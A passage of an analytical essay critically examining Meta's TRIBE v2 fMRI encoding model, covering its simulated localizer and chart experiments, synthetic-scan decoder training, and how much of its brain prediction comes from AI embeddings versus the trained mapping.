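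Scotti and Tripathy described the equivalent curve for TRIBE v1 as "sub-linear and plateauing". The two descriptions are similar, because a logarithmic curve also flattens when plotted against hours, though it never stops rising. Further gains of this kind will soon require much more data.

Scores cannot keep rising indefinitely, because they cannot pass the noise ceiling. d'Ascoli and colleagues take the growth so far as a sign that this limit "is yet to be reached". That seems right for the brain as a whole, but TRIBE v1 was already near its estimated ceiling in auditory and language areas, so most of the remaining improvement would have to come from other areas.

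Adding variety to the training data may improve predictions less than adding hours of recordings. Moussa and Toneva trained their model on brain recordings of six people watching *Friends*, and adding data from stories from The Moth did not consistently improve its predictions. They suspect that datasets recorded in different ways need to be combined more carefully. TRIBE v2 combines such datasets, but its published growth curve covers only the Courtois participants, so it doesn't show whether variety helps less than hours.

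### What the scores imply about similarity

These results solidly support the claim that AI embeddings contain information that predicts brain activity. TRIBE v1 made useful predictions for films unlike its training material, and TRIBE v2 did so for hundreds of people who were not in its training data. Chance, drift and memorised episodes of *Friends* cannot plausibly explain all of this success. The information concerns the slow part of the brain response that people share, and the scores alone don't show how much the trained mapping contributes to the predictions.

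Because that mapping can rearrange the embeddings, the results provide very little evidence about whether the brain and the AI models share a geometry, and almost no evidence that they compute in the same way.

d'Ascoli and colleagues take a more generous view of what prediction can establish. In the TRIBE v1 paper they argue that "epistemology is ordered", meaning that scientific insights are most legitimate when they come from the model that predicts best, and that winning the contest gives their approach scientific credit. Gifford and colleagues, who ran the contest, are more cautious. They write that better prediction does not by itself bring better explanation, although it can help researchers to reject bad theories and find promising ones.

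The evidence better fits the cautious view that a higher prediction score doesn't by itself show a closer resemblance to the brain. On spoken stories, Moussa and Toneva's model beat TRIBE v2 in auditory and temporal language areas, even though it has 12.9 million trainable parameters to TRIBE v2's roughly 177 million and uses one small speech model where TRIBE v2 uses three much larger extractors. If a higher score meant a closer resemblance, this small speech model would have to process language more like a person than Llama and Wav2Vec-Bert do together. A simpler explanation is that Moussa and Toneva adjusted the speech model itself on brain scans, while Meta deliberately left its extractors unadjusted. Without that adjustment, the zero-shot performance of Moussa and Toneva's model fell to about 60% of its previous level.

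## Simulated experiments checked against human results

Much of what neuroscientists know about specialised brain areas comes from controlled experiments, in which people in a scanner look at isolated photographs or read single sentences. TRIBE v2 learned from films, video clips and spoken stories, so simulating these experiments tests whether its predictions hold for very different material. It also tests the promise in Meta's announcement that researchers will be able to try out hypotheses "without the need for human subjects in every experiment".

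### How a localizer works

A localizer finds the brain area that responds more to one category than to others. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* describes a standard version, in which people look at faces, scenes, objects and scrambled objects for 16 minutes and press a button when a picture repeats. Researchers then subtract the responses to the other categories from the response to one category, such as faces.

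Suppose a location on the underside of the brain responds with 1.4 to faces, 0.5 to places, 0.9 to bodies and 0.4 to written characters. Subtracting the average of the last three, 0.6, from the response to faces gives a face contrast of 0.8. Another location, at the back of the brain, responds with 1.2 to every picture, so its face contrast is 0. The subtraction removes the response to seeing any picture and leaves the response specific to faces.

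d'Ascoli and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on TRIBE v2, using the shared output layer that predicts an average person. They turned each photograph into a one-second still video and fed the videos to the model in random order, one every eight seconds. For each photograph they took the predicted activity five seconds after it appeared, then subtracted the average prediction for the other categories. (A figure caption in the paper describes a regression instead of this plain subtraction.)

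The predicted response peaks at five seconds, which d'Ascoli and colleagues present as the delay expected from blood flow. The match is weak evidence, though, because they built a five-second shift into the training data.

### Faces, places, bodies and written characters

The human results came from Individual Brain Charting (IBC), a project that scans the same dozen or so people as they do many tasks. IBC's *All tasks* reports over 80 tasks, with stimuli that anyone can download. None of these scans were in TRIBE v2's training data.

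For all four categories, the predicted map highlighted the area that human studies had identified: the fusiform face area for faces, the parahippocampal place area for places, the extrastriate body area for bodies and the visual word-form area for written characters. The result for written characters is perhaps the most impressive, since written words presumably appear on screen much less often than faces do in a sitcom.

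To measure agreement, d'Ascoli and colleagues divided the cortex into 360 parcels and averaged the contrast within each one, in the model's map and in the IBC map. They computed the correlation between the two sets of 360 values. This differs from an encoding score, which compares activity over time. A high correlation here means that the parcels with the strongest predicted preference for faces also have the strongest measured preference.

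The correlations were statistically significant, but they are a coarse check. The fusiform face area is one parcel in each hemisphere, or 2 of the 360, so the correlation mostly reflects the rest of the cortex. It also does not measure the size of the contrasts. And because it compares 360 parcels rather than the 20,484 points that TRIBE v2 predicts, a good match does not show that the fine detail is right.

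The paper also leaves some doubt about which parcels the highlighted areas refer to. It names nine areas of interest across the visual and language experiments but lists only eight matching parcels. The area without a listed parcel is probably a visual one. This doesn't affect the correlations, which use every parcel.

### Speech, pain and sentences

The language experiments needed more improvisation. d'Ascoli and colleagues report these results:

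| Comparison | What TRIBE v2 received | What the predicted map showed |
|---|---|---|
| Speech and non-speech parts of a film | Segments of the Algonauts films | Auditory association cortex, and more weakly the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area |
| Speech and natural sounds | Sound clips | The same areas |
| Emotional and physical pain | Translated sentences in a synthetic voice | Temporo-parietal junction and middle temporal gyrus |
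| Sentences and word lists | Translated text in a synthetic voice | More activity on the left, and in areas linked to meaning |
| Complex and simple sentences | Translated sentences in a synthetic voice | More activity on the left, and in Broca's area, which is linked to grammar |

These are the areas expected from earlier research, and they match the IBC maps fairly well. But the simulated experiments differ from the originals in ways that affect some of the results.

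The IBC participants read French sentences. d'Ascoli and colleagues translated the text into English, converted it to speech with a text-to-speech program, and used a speech recogniser to find when each word began. They therefore compared people reading French with a model of people listening to English. Broad differences, such as that between a sentence and a list of words, should remain despite these changes. The difference between complex and simple sentences is more likely to be lost, because a translator can easily simplify an awkward French clause. The experiments were conducted in English, so they cannot test the zero-shot predictions for new languages that Meta also advertises.

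The film comparison may have tested TRIBE v2 on its own training data. The film from the original experiment was not available for download, so d'Ascoli and colleagues used segments from the Algonauts dataset, which also supplied most of the model's training data. They do not report whether they held these segments out of training. If they drew on the whole dataset, the model had already learned from scans of people watching most of these segments, and the result would be weak evidence of how it handles new stimuli. The comparison between speech and natural sounds gave a similar map without using those films.

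People in a scanner also usually have a task. In the standard pain localizer, they read a story and rate how much the main character suffers, from 1 to 4. TRIBE v2 cannot receive instructions or press a button, but it still predicted more activity for emotional pain than for physical pain at the temporo-parietal junction, an area involved in thinking about other people's minds. This response may depend mostly on the text and only a little on the task. However, stories about grief use different words from stories about broken legs, so Llama's embeddings would differ between them even if nothing in the model corresponded to thinking about another person's mind.

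### What a correct map shows

Nothing in the AI models determines where on the cortex a response appears, so a correct map is not by itself evidence that the models organise the world as the brain does.

Suppose someone had swapped two areas in every training scan, labelling the fusiform recordings as auditory cortex and the auditory recordings as fusiform. Each location has its own weights in TRIBE v2's output layer, and no other part of the model uses information about where a location lies. Training would have reached the same accuracy with the two sets of weights exchanged, and the finished model would have put faces in auditory cortex. The three feature extractors would be identical in both cases. The correct location therefore shows only that the trained mapping learned it from the scans. (The same caution applies to the familiar brain networks that d'Ascoli and colleagues found in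 the output layer.)

The predicted difference between categories comes from the embeddings. If V-JEPA 2 produced the same embedding for a face and a beach, TRIBE v2 would predict the same activity for both, and the contrast would be zero everywhere. So a correct face map shows that the embeddings separate faces from other things. It also shows that the embedding features that accompany fusiform activity in films still accompany it in isolated photographs. This is good support for the information claim, because it extends that claim to material quite unlike the training data.

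Reproducing the four maps is also a fairly weak test. An extractor that output only one of four labels (face, place, body or character) could produce the same maps. The network that Yamins and colleagues tested in 2014 passed a harder test, because it predicted more than category labels could.

Other embeddings can produce a correct map too. Moussa and Toneva simulated a language localizer on their smaller model, which receives only sound. They compared its predictions for 32 pairs of 18-second recordings, each with clear speech and a version too distorted to understand. The predicted difference was strongest in language areas of the left hemisphere, as in people, although the model had learned only from scans of people watching *Friends*. Unlike Meta, they had adjusted the underlying speech model on brain scans, so some of the distinction between clear and distorted speech may have come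 from those scans.

### Where the maps fail

If the distinctions have to come from the embeddings, TRIBE v2 should fail on any distinction the embeddings lack, even one that is clear in the training scans. Strawa (2026) tested this in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* with the stimuli that researchers use to map the senses.

In people, images in the left half of the visual field activate the right side of early visual cortex, and vice versa. Strawa showed the released TRIBE v2 model flickering checkerboards on one side of the screen or the other and found almost no such difference. The effect size was 0.05, compared with 2.73 for a simulated brain with a normal map of the visual field in the same analysis. This is expected because TRIBE v2 averages V-JEPA 2's embeddings over the whole picture.

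That averaging preserves motion, and the model did very well on it. When Strawa compared moving dots with still ones, 22% of the top 1% of motion-sensitive points on the predicted map fell in MT+, the brain's main motion area. MT+ covers only 0.42% of the cortex, so this is about fifty times the share expected by chance.

The result for sound is harder to explain. In the primary auditory cortex, neighbouring places respond most strongly to similar pitches. Strawa used tones spanning five octaves and found that the preferred pitch hardly varied across TRIBE v2's auditory areas. The preferred pitches of the middle half of the locations fell within 0.14 octaves of one another, compared with 2 octaves in the simulated brain. TRIBE v2 averages video over the picture but does not average audio over pitch, so the cause could be the speech model, the training data (mostly speech and film sound) or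 the trained mapping. The primary auditory cortex also has only about 45 points at this resolution, which makes a fine gradient hard to detect but probably does not explain the near-total lack of variation.

Strawa also found that small choices can change a simulated result. One set of expanding rings produced no map of distance from the centre of gaze, but rings of a different size or shape did. Someone who tried only the second set could have reported the map without knowing that it depended on the choice of rings. Removing a silent audio track from the dot videos also cut MT+'s share of the most motion-sensitive points from 22% to 11%, though a person watching would notice no difference.

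A localizer can also hide problems because it compares only the categories the researcher chose. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, avoided this by searching for the picture that would most excite a given area. They started from a random image and adjusted it over 3,000 small steps, each in the direction that raised the area's predicted activity relative to the rest of the cortex. They did this five times for each of seven visual areas.

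For the fusiform face area, the process produced eyes, noses and mouths. For the motion area, it produced streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the pictures were still. Both results are striking because nobody told the model what these areas respond to. But the pictures for the place area were fields of parallel lines that Bladon and Bent would not call scenes. TRIBE v2 passes the localizer for places, yet straight edges, which are common in buildings and rooms, may drive its predictions there.

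The best face image also raised the predicted activity to 0.34, about four times the 0.08 for a photograph of a real face. The ratio is rough because the comparison used only one photograph, but it suggests that the model's face area responds strongly to patterns that no real face contains. Nobody has yet shown these images to people in a scanner to test whether their brains respond the same way.

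### A test with charts

Faces and places are textbook cases with large effects. Charts are a harder test because the differences are subtler and TRIBE v2 wasn't designed with charts in mind. In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) tested whether TRIBE v2 could replicate a 2018 experiment by Walden and colleagues, who had scanned 20 people as they answered questions about two kinds of chart. Bubble charts show each data point as a separate mark, while surface charts show the data as a three-dimensional landscape.

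Nasirzadeh Orang and While obtained the original charts, 60 matched pairs in colour and 60 in greyscale, and turned each chart into a silent three-second video. For each pair, they subtracted TRIBE v2's predicted response to the bubble chart from its predicted response to the surface chart, then averaged the results over the pairs. Walden and colleagues had reported 14 differences on the cortex, and TRIBE v2 predicted the correct direction for 11 of them (7 of 9 in colour and 4 of 5 in greyscale).

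Fourteen tosses of a fair coin would give a result at least this good, 11 or more heads, about 3% of the time. The tosses have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 equally likely outcomes, and 470 of these (2.9%) have at least 11 heads: 364 have exactly 11, 91 have 12, 14 have 13 and 1 has 14.

However, this calculation assumes that the 14 effects are independent, and they are not. The left and right fusiform areas count as two effects in the colour experiment, and the right one appears again in greyscale. If the effects came in seven pairs that were always right or wrong together, guessing would get at least 10 of the 14 right 23% of the time and at least 12 right 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but could be luck.

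Nasirzadeh Orang and While conclude that the agreement was mainly in visual areas. The predicted direction was right for 7 of 8 effects in occipital and fusiform areas and 4 of 6 elsewhere, which is a modest contrast. The sizes of the predicted differences are better evidence for the conclusion, since those in frontal areas were all about 0.02 or less, while those in visual areas reached 0.14.

Weak frontal effects are understandable because the original participants had a question to answer, while TRIBE v2 received only the chart. The missing question is a less convincing explanation for the mismatch in the left superior parietal lobule, an area involved in spatial vision. In the colour experiment, people responded more strongly there to bubble charts, but the model predicted a weaker response. It made the same prediction for the greyscale charts.

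The three wrong predictions would have been difficult to spot without the human data. Nasirzadeh Orang and While calculated a 95% confidence interval for each difference, and the intervals for all three excluded zero. The model always gives the same output for the same input, so these intervals measure only how much its predictions vary from chart to chart, not whether they are right about people. A researcher who used TRIBE v2 in place of a scanner would have had 14 seemingly reliable predictions and no way to tell which three were wrong.

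### Training image decoders on synthetic scans

A localizer averages over many pictures, so it cannot show whether the prediction for any single picture is informative. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using TRIBE v2's predictions to train decoding models that identify which picture a person was viewing. The study comes from Meta, and some of the researchers also built TRIBE v2.

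Decoders need many hours of scans from each person. Benchetrit and colleagues trained a decoder on a portion of the real scans plus TRIBE v2's predicted scans for thousands of other photographs, then tested it only on real scans. For each test scan, the decoder ranked all the test pictures by how well they matched the scan, and it succeeded if the right picture was in the top ten.

They used two datasets with four people in each. The Natural Scenes Dataset has 1,000 test pictures, so guessing succeeds 1% of the time. BOLD5000 has 112, so guessing succeeds about 9% of the time.

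When real scans were scarce, adding synthetic scans raised the success rate by up to 68% in relative terms, which would take a decoder from 10% to about 17%. On BOLD5000, a simple linear decoder trained on about 4 hours of real scans plus synthetic ones matched a decoder trained on all 13.3 hours of real scans. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, 7 hours of real scans plus synthetic ones gave the same performance as 10 hours of real scans.

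The study's best control shuffled the synthetic scans, pairing each photograph with the prediction for a different one. Shuffling removed much of the benefit, and the correctly matched scans did better on average for each of the eight people. The decoders therefore gained from what TRIBE v2 predicted for particular pictures, not only from having more examples that looked like brain scans. This is stronger evidence for the information claim than the localizers are, because a category label alone could not distinguish one beach from another.

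The savings in scanning time may be smaller in practice. People in the Natural Scenes Dataset saw each picture three times, but Benchetrit and colleagues kept only one randomly chosen response per picture, to match the single prediction that TRIBE v2 makes. A laboratory would normally average the repeats to reduce noise, which would make the real data more valuable. More powerful decoders also gained less from synthetic scans than linear ones did, and adding too many made some decoders worse.

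TRIBE v2's synthetic scans alone were a poor substitute for real ones. A linear decoder trained only on them did no better than chance on the Natural Scenes Dataset and slightly better than chance on BOLD5000. The more powerful decoders beat chance on both datasets but still did best with real scans. This is partly because TRIBE v2 predicts an average person's brain responses, while each decoder has to interpret one particular person's scans. A decoder trained on someone else's real scans would probably do poorly too, but the study did not include that comparison, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from individual differences rather than errors in TRIBE v2's predictions.

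## How much of the match comes from the AI embeddings

The results so far depend on both the embeddings and the trained mapping, but only the embeddings' contribution is evidence about whether AI resembles the brain. The mapping was trained on brain scans, so we would expect its output to look like brain activity. To interpret TRIBE v2's success, we therefore have to estimate how much each contributed.

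### The same embeddings with a simpler mapping

d'Ascoli and colleagues kept the embeddings but simplified the mapping in their linear baseline, which replaces TRIBE v2's transformer with a convolution (a weighted sum over neighbouring moments). The baseline keeps the original projections before this step and the output layer after it. It learned more slowly than TRIBE v2, so the researchers trained it for up to 30 passes through the data instead of 15.

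TRIBE v2 beat the linear baseline on every dataset where d'Ascoli and colleagues compared the two. Both models receive the same embeddings from Llama, Wav2Vec-Bert and V-JEPA 2, so the researchers attribute the gap to TRIBE v2's transformer. The comparison was designed to isolate the transformer's contribution, and the reasoning is mostly sound. But it also means that the gain over the linear baseline is not evidence that AI representations resemble the brain. The baseline's lower score is the better guide to resemblance.

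(The "several-fold improvements in accuracy" in the paper's abstract apparently come from the less even contest against linear models trained from scratch on each new person.)

For TRIBE v1, d'Ascoli and colleagues reported how much the score fell when they removed parts of the model:

| Version of TRIBE v1 | Encoding score |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.31 |
| Trained separately for each person | 0.29 |
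| Without the transformer | 0.23 |

Without the transformer, v1's correlation score fell from 0.31 to 0.23, about three quarters of its original value. The variance explained, which is the square of the correlation, fell from 0.096 to 0.053, a little over half. The transformer's share of the match therefore depends on which measure is used, even within one experiment.

The 0.08 drop also reflects more than the switch to a linear mapping. Removing the transformer took away v1's main way of combining information from different moments, which matters because the blood response to a single word unfolds over many seconds. The v2 baseline is fairer because it can combine nine seconds of embeddings, but TRIBE v2 can use 100 seconds, so some of its advantage may come from the longer window.

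The way researchers fit a linear model matters too. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports that a small nonlinear network seemed to predict fMRI better than a weighted sum, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers re-fitted the final weights with an exact formula. The v2 baseline learned its weights gradually, as TRIBE v2 did, without the penalty on large weights that linear encoding models usually include. A carefully tuned linear model might close some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

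The score also depends on how much data is used to fit the mapping. TRIBE v2's score kept rising as d'Ascoli and colleagues added hours of scans, but the three extractors stayed the same, so the AI embeddings had not become more brain-like. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) reports the same pattern across vision models. Of the factors varied in that study, the amount of brain data used to fit the mapping affected the score most, more than the amount of pretraining the AI models had received.

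An encoding score depends on the embeddings, the mapping and the training data together. A low score can therefore mean that the researchers had too few scans to find the right weights for the mapping, even if the embeddings contain everything needed.

### What a flexible mapping can hide

A nonlinear mapping can connect two representations that are arranged quite differently. Suppose a video model outputs 1 when the person on screen is a woman and 0 for a man, and an audio model does the same for the voice. Suppose also that one brain location responds only when the face and voice are both female or both male.

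| Clip | Video number | Audio number | Brain response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's face, man's voice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Man's face, woman's voice | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman's face, man's voice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman's face, woman's voice | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any weighted sum of the two numbers has a correlation of 0 with this response, or an undefined correlation if the sum is constant. But a mapping that also multiplies the two numbers can predict the response correctly for every clip. If v is the video number and a is the audio number, the formula 1 − v − a + 2va gives 1, 0, 0 and 1, for a correlation of 1.

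The two matching clips are at opposite corners of the embedding space, (0, 0) and (1, 1), but produce the same brain response. Neither AI model compared the face with the voice. The mapping learned that comparison from the brain scans, and even a perfect score would not show this.

*Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem when researchers want to know which layer of a vision network best matches a brain area. A powerful mapping can turn an early layer's embeddings into something like a late layer's, because the network itself performs that transformation. Both layers then predict the area well, so the comparison no longer shows which one matches it better.

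Ivanova and colleagues argue that whether to use a linear mapping should depend on the goal. Researchers who want to simulate experiments mainly need accuracy, so they have no theoretical reason to restrict the mapping and could even use raw pixels as input. Meta built TRIBE v2 largely for simulation, and the transformer suits that goal. But if accurate predictions from raw pixels would serve just as well, accuracy alone can't show that the AI embeddings are brain-like.

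Linear mappings can also mislead. For example, they can decode the orientation of lines from fMRI of the primary visual cortex partly because of quirks in how voxels sample the map of the visual field, rather than how neurons process orientation. Ivanova and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how complex a mapping is instead of classifying it as linear or nonlinear. One rough measure is the number of fitted weights. The convolution in the v2 baseline would have about 12 million (9 × 1,152 × 1,152) if it connects every input to every output. TRIBE v2's transformer has well over 100 million.

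*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the mapping from an AI model to a brain should be only as flexible as it needs to be to predict one brain from another. If people's brains differ by a certain kind of transformation, an AI model that differs from them by the same kind could be indistinguishable from another person's brain in this comparison.

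The first test used a simulated population of neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. A seven-layer mapping predicted one network's responses from another's very well, but it also made the networks' different layers look more alike than a stricter mapping did. In fMRI of people viewing photographs, ridge regression, a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights, was best both at predicting responses in one person's brain area from another's and at telling areas apart. But the dataset had only 1,000 pictures, too few to test a seven-layer mapping fairly.

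By this standard, TRIBE v2's mapping is more flexible than it should be for measuring resemblance. But the standard comes from work on still photographs, and a mapping for films also has to account for time.

### Are AI and brain representations linearly related?

d'Ascoli and colleagues justify the transformer partly by rejecting a linear relation between AI and brain representations. In the v1 paper they called linearity "a likely incorrect assumption", but in the v2 paper they treat it as known to be false. The stronger wording rests on Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, which the TRIBE papers cite under its earlier title, *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?*

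That paper doesn't establish the claim. Linsley and colleagues used only linear mappings to predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex from many vision networks. They found that networks that are very good at recognising objects have become worse at predicting this activity. This could mean that the newer networks lack information the brain uses, or that they have it in a form a linear mapping can't extract. They didn't test nonlinear mappings, so the neural data alone can't show which explanation is right.

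They favour the idea that newer networks use different visual features from people, and they have evidence that doesn't depend on a mapping to brain activity. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of pictures they found useful for recognising objects. The most accurate networks relied on different parts, such as the background. If the newer networks do use different features, a flexible mapping that restored their brain scores would hide the difference.

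At least for still images, the relation between embeddings and fMRI looks close to linear. *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (2025) compared linear and nonlinear encoding models that used the same embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. The two kinds of model predicted nearly all brain locations equally well, with only subtle differences in higher areas. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026) found that linear mappings beat simple nonlinear ones for decoding. It suggests this is because each fMRI value averages over enormous numbers of neurons and over time, which smooths away much of the neurons' nonlinear behaviour.

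If this also holds for films, TRIBE v2's transformer probably helps mainly by combining information across time and senses, and less by changing what each extractor represents. That would suggest that more of the match comes from the embeddings themselves. This is a guess, because nobody has separated these contributions in TRIBE v2.

### What the mapping cannot supply

One argument in the embeddings' favour is that the mapping also has to model the blood response, which is separate from how the brain represents films. That response is not quite linear, and Ivanova and colleagues argue that a mapping should include what scientists know about it. Otherwise a comparison may favour embeddings that vary slowly, as blood flow does, over embeddings that better match the activity of neurons.

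TRIBE's transformer does seem to account for some of the blood-flow delay. In the conference version of the v1 paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues report that its attention, the weighting that determines which moments it draws on, peaks at 5 to 10 seconds, about as expected from blood flow. Any part of the transformer's gain that comes from handling this delay doesn't reduce the embeddings' share of the match.

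The mapping also receives only the embeddings, not the film itself, and its weights stay fixed after training. It can predict responses to a new film only if the embeddings contain information about that film that relates to brain activity in the same way as during training.

The extractors also do most of the computing, although the mapping is large by the standards of brain research. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) estimates that TRIBE v2's projections and transformer, which make up the mapping, need about 540 million operations for each second of film. Llama has about three billion weights, so it needs roughly six billion operations to process one token.

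Still, successful prediction on new films doesn't show how much the embeddings add to the raw video. V-JEPA 2 takes information already in the video and puts it in a format where a face or a moving car may be easy to pick out. A mapping that started from pixels would have to learn to recognise faces from brain scans alone, and 451.6 hours of noisy scans may well not be enough. The embeddings therefore contribute to the match to the extent that they make the brain's responses easier to learn. A direct test would train the same transformer on pixels and sound waves, but neither TRIBE paper reports one.

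Other work suggests that unmodified embeddings account for much of the match. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, a weighted sum of embeddings from a frozen model scored 0.2907, which is 89% of the 0.3263 reached by fine-tuning the model on brain scans. The improvement disappeared when the researchers trained on scans shifted in time relative to the stimulus, which suggests that the fine-tuned model had learned something real about the brain's response.

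The most direct evidence from TRIBE itself comes from an experiment that changed the embeddings. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained text-only versions of v1 and varied how many preceding words Llama received with each new word. The score kept rising as the number of preceding words increased to 1,024.

At an ordinary speaking pace, 1,024 words take about seven minutes. The transformer in TRIBE v1 processed only 149 seconds at a time (100 scans, 1.49 seconds apart), so it had no direct access to most of those words, and any useful information from further back had to reach it through Llama's embeddings. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that TRIBE captures meaning well beyond the sentence.

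That is plausible, but Llama's embeddings might also reveal roughly how much time has passed, because Llama has few earlier words to work with near the start of a recording. The v1 data still contained slow drift, so this timing information alone could raise the score. Repeating the experiment on v2's detrended data would help rule this out.

### Removing text, sound or video

d'Ascoli and colleagues also retrained v1 with some of its three streams missing:

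| Streams available | Encoding score |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.22 |
| Audio | 0.24 |
| Video | 0.25 |
| Text and video | 0.30 |
| Text, audio and video | 0.31 |

The text, audio and video streams overlap a lot. Audio alone scores 0.24, but adding it to text and video raises the score by only 0.01. Llama's input already includes the dialogue, and the text stream also indicates when people are talking, so text already provides much of what audio could contribute. An ablation measures only what the remaining streams can't replace, which may be much less than the removed stream contains, so the small gain from audio doesn't mean that sound hardly matters to the brain.

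The order is the same in TRIBE v2, where text alone does worst, audio does better, and video does best. d'Ascoli and colleagues also mapped which stream best predicts each part of the cortex. Audio is the best predictor near the auditory cortex. Video is best in the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, where visual processing begins, and in the parietal lobe above it. Text is best in language areas and in much of the prefrontal lobe.

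A neuroscientist would expect this, which is reassuring about the method, but it is weaker evidence about the particular AI models, because almost any reasonable description of the soundtrack should predict activity in auditory cortex better than a description of the picture. The text result is more interesting because Llama's embeddings are the best predictor across large areas well outside auditory and visual cortex, even though Llama never receives the sound or the picture.

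When d'Ascoli and colleagues coloured the brain by how well each stream predicts it, parts of the ventricles appeared as areas for text and audio combined. This result calls for caution, because the ventricles are filled with fluid and have no neurons that could combine words and sounds.

Using all three streams helped most around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, where v2 scored up to 50% higher than the best single stream. The largest gains in v1 were about 30%, also in areas that combine several kinds of information. d'Ascoli and colleagues take this as evidence that the model "effectively captures interactions between modalities".

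But a gain of this size doesn't require interaction. Suppose half the variance at a brain location comes from neurons that respond to the picture and the other half from neurons that respond to the sound, with no link between the two. A perfect video model's predictions would have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with activity there, and so would a perfect audio model's. Adding the two predictions would give a correlation of 1, which is 41% higher. With three equal, independent sources, the gain would be 73%. Since each fMRI value covers a huge number of neurons, mixtures like this are likely, especially where the visual and auditory parts of the brain meet.

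Combining models can help even when they all process the same sense. In *MultiFlow*, several vision models together scored 0.2043, compared with 0.1932 for the best single model. Some of the benefit of TRIBE's three streams may likewise come from having more embeddings.

Adding embeddings doesn't always improve accuracy, though. In the primary visual cortex, the video-only version of TRIBE v1 did better than the full model. The full model had the same video embeddings, so its lower accuracy there came from how its mapping used the extra streams. The same embeddings can therefore score higher or lower in a given area depending on what else the mapping is learning.

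Each of TRIBE's extractors handles one kind of input, so any combining of picture, sound and words has to happen in the trained mapping. D'Ascoli and colleagues chose this design because they suspect that AI models combine the senses differently from the brain, and they want an encoding model to learn the best combination itself. If TRIBE v2 combines the senses as people do, it learned this from people's brain scans, so its success in these areas can't show that AI models do the same without training on scans.

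Some evidence suggests that AI models do part of the useful combining of pictures, sound and text, although TRIBE's design cannot show this. In *MIRAGE*, Gokce, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf built an encoding model on Qwen3-Omni, an AI model that processes all three together. Its embeddings consistently predicted brain activity better when it processed the three inputs jointly than when it processed each separately and the embeddings were combined afterwards.

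### The five networks in the output layer

d'Ascoli and colleagues also looked inside the trained mapping for patterns that neuroscientists would recognise. They applied independent component analysis (ICA) to the weights of the shared output layer. This method looks for a few underlying patterns that, mixed in different proportions, approximately reproduce a large table of numbers.

The researchers set the number of patterns to five. The resulting maps resembled five well-known brain systems: the primary auditory cortex, the language network, the motion area, the visual system and the default mode network, which is often active when people's minds wander. To check the resemblance, they compared the patterns with maps from NeuroSynth, a tool that builds brain maps from keywords in published studies. Each pattern correlated strongly with the map for one keyword.

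The match suggests that the output layer has learned sensible structure and not just noise. But that structure would probably appear with quite different AI models. Suppose activity at two points in the auditory cortex always rises and falls together in the scans, while activity at a point in the visual cortex follows a different pattern. To predict the two auditory points well, the output layer needs similar weights for both, whatever its inputs represent. ICA then groups the two points because their activity was similar in the scans.

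Brain networks of this kind are visible even when people aren't watching a film. For the five networks, d'Ascoli and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Damoiseaux and colleagues, which found consistent networks in people resting in a scanner. The networks are a feature of the brain, so any model fitted to enough brain scans could pick them up.

If ICA on the linear baseline's output layer, or on the recordings themselves, produces the same five maps, then the maps are not evidence of anything special about the transformer or the embeddings. The v2 paper reports neither analysis.

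### Missing controls

The v2 paper has no experiment that replaces the feature extractors while keeping the rest of the model the same. The modality ablations remove whole streams, and the linear baseline changes only the mapping, so neither shows how much of the score depends on what the AI models learned in training.

The most useful control would be to replace the extractors with untrained copies with the same architecture but random weights, because even random embeddings carry information about the stimulus. An untrained Llama still produces embeddings only when someone speaks, and it usually gives different words different embeddings. TRIBE's transformer could use both the timing of speech and the differences between words to predict activity in auditory and language areas. Caucheteux and King's untrained language models predicted brain activity better than chance even with a linear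 mapping, and a more powerful mapping might extract more information from random embeddings.

Such controls have shown that a model's training can matter a great deal when the mapping is flexible. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* used a neural network to align different people's brain scans using embeddings from a vision model. The method retrieved the right match 46.2% of the time with the trained vision model, 6.6% with an untrained one, and 1.0% when the trained model's embeddings were shuffled among the pictures. A similar drop for TRIBE v2 would greatly strengthen the case that its match with the brain comes from the embeddings.

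How much the AI embeddings contribute to the match could differ between brain areas. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found that small untrained vision networks matched the primary visual cortex better than trained ones when the test pictures were larger than those used in training. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) then showed that the result depends on how researchers normalise the data. An average over the whole cortex could therefore hide areas where training makes little difference.

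If TRIBE v2 scored about the same with an older language model in place of Llama, its success would depend on something many AI models share rather than on anything special about Llama. Fitting a plain weighted sum at each stage of the model, from the raw embeddings to the transformer's output, as Gokce and colleagues did for *MIRAGE*, would show where the predictive information becomes easy to read.

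These controls are all feasible because Meta's code is public and fitting the mapping takes little compute. Generating the new embeddings would take the most compute.

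## Comparisons between AI models that ask why embeddings predict the brain

TRIBE v2 always uses the same three extractors, so we can't tell from its scores which properties of an AI model make its embeddings good at predicting brain activity. Other researchers have studied this by comparing different AI models on the same brain recordings, usually predicting brain activity as a weighted sum of the embedding's values.

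### Three explanations

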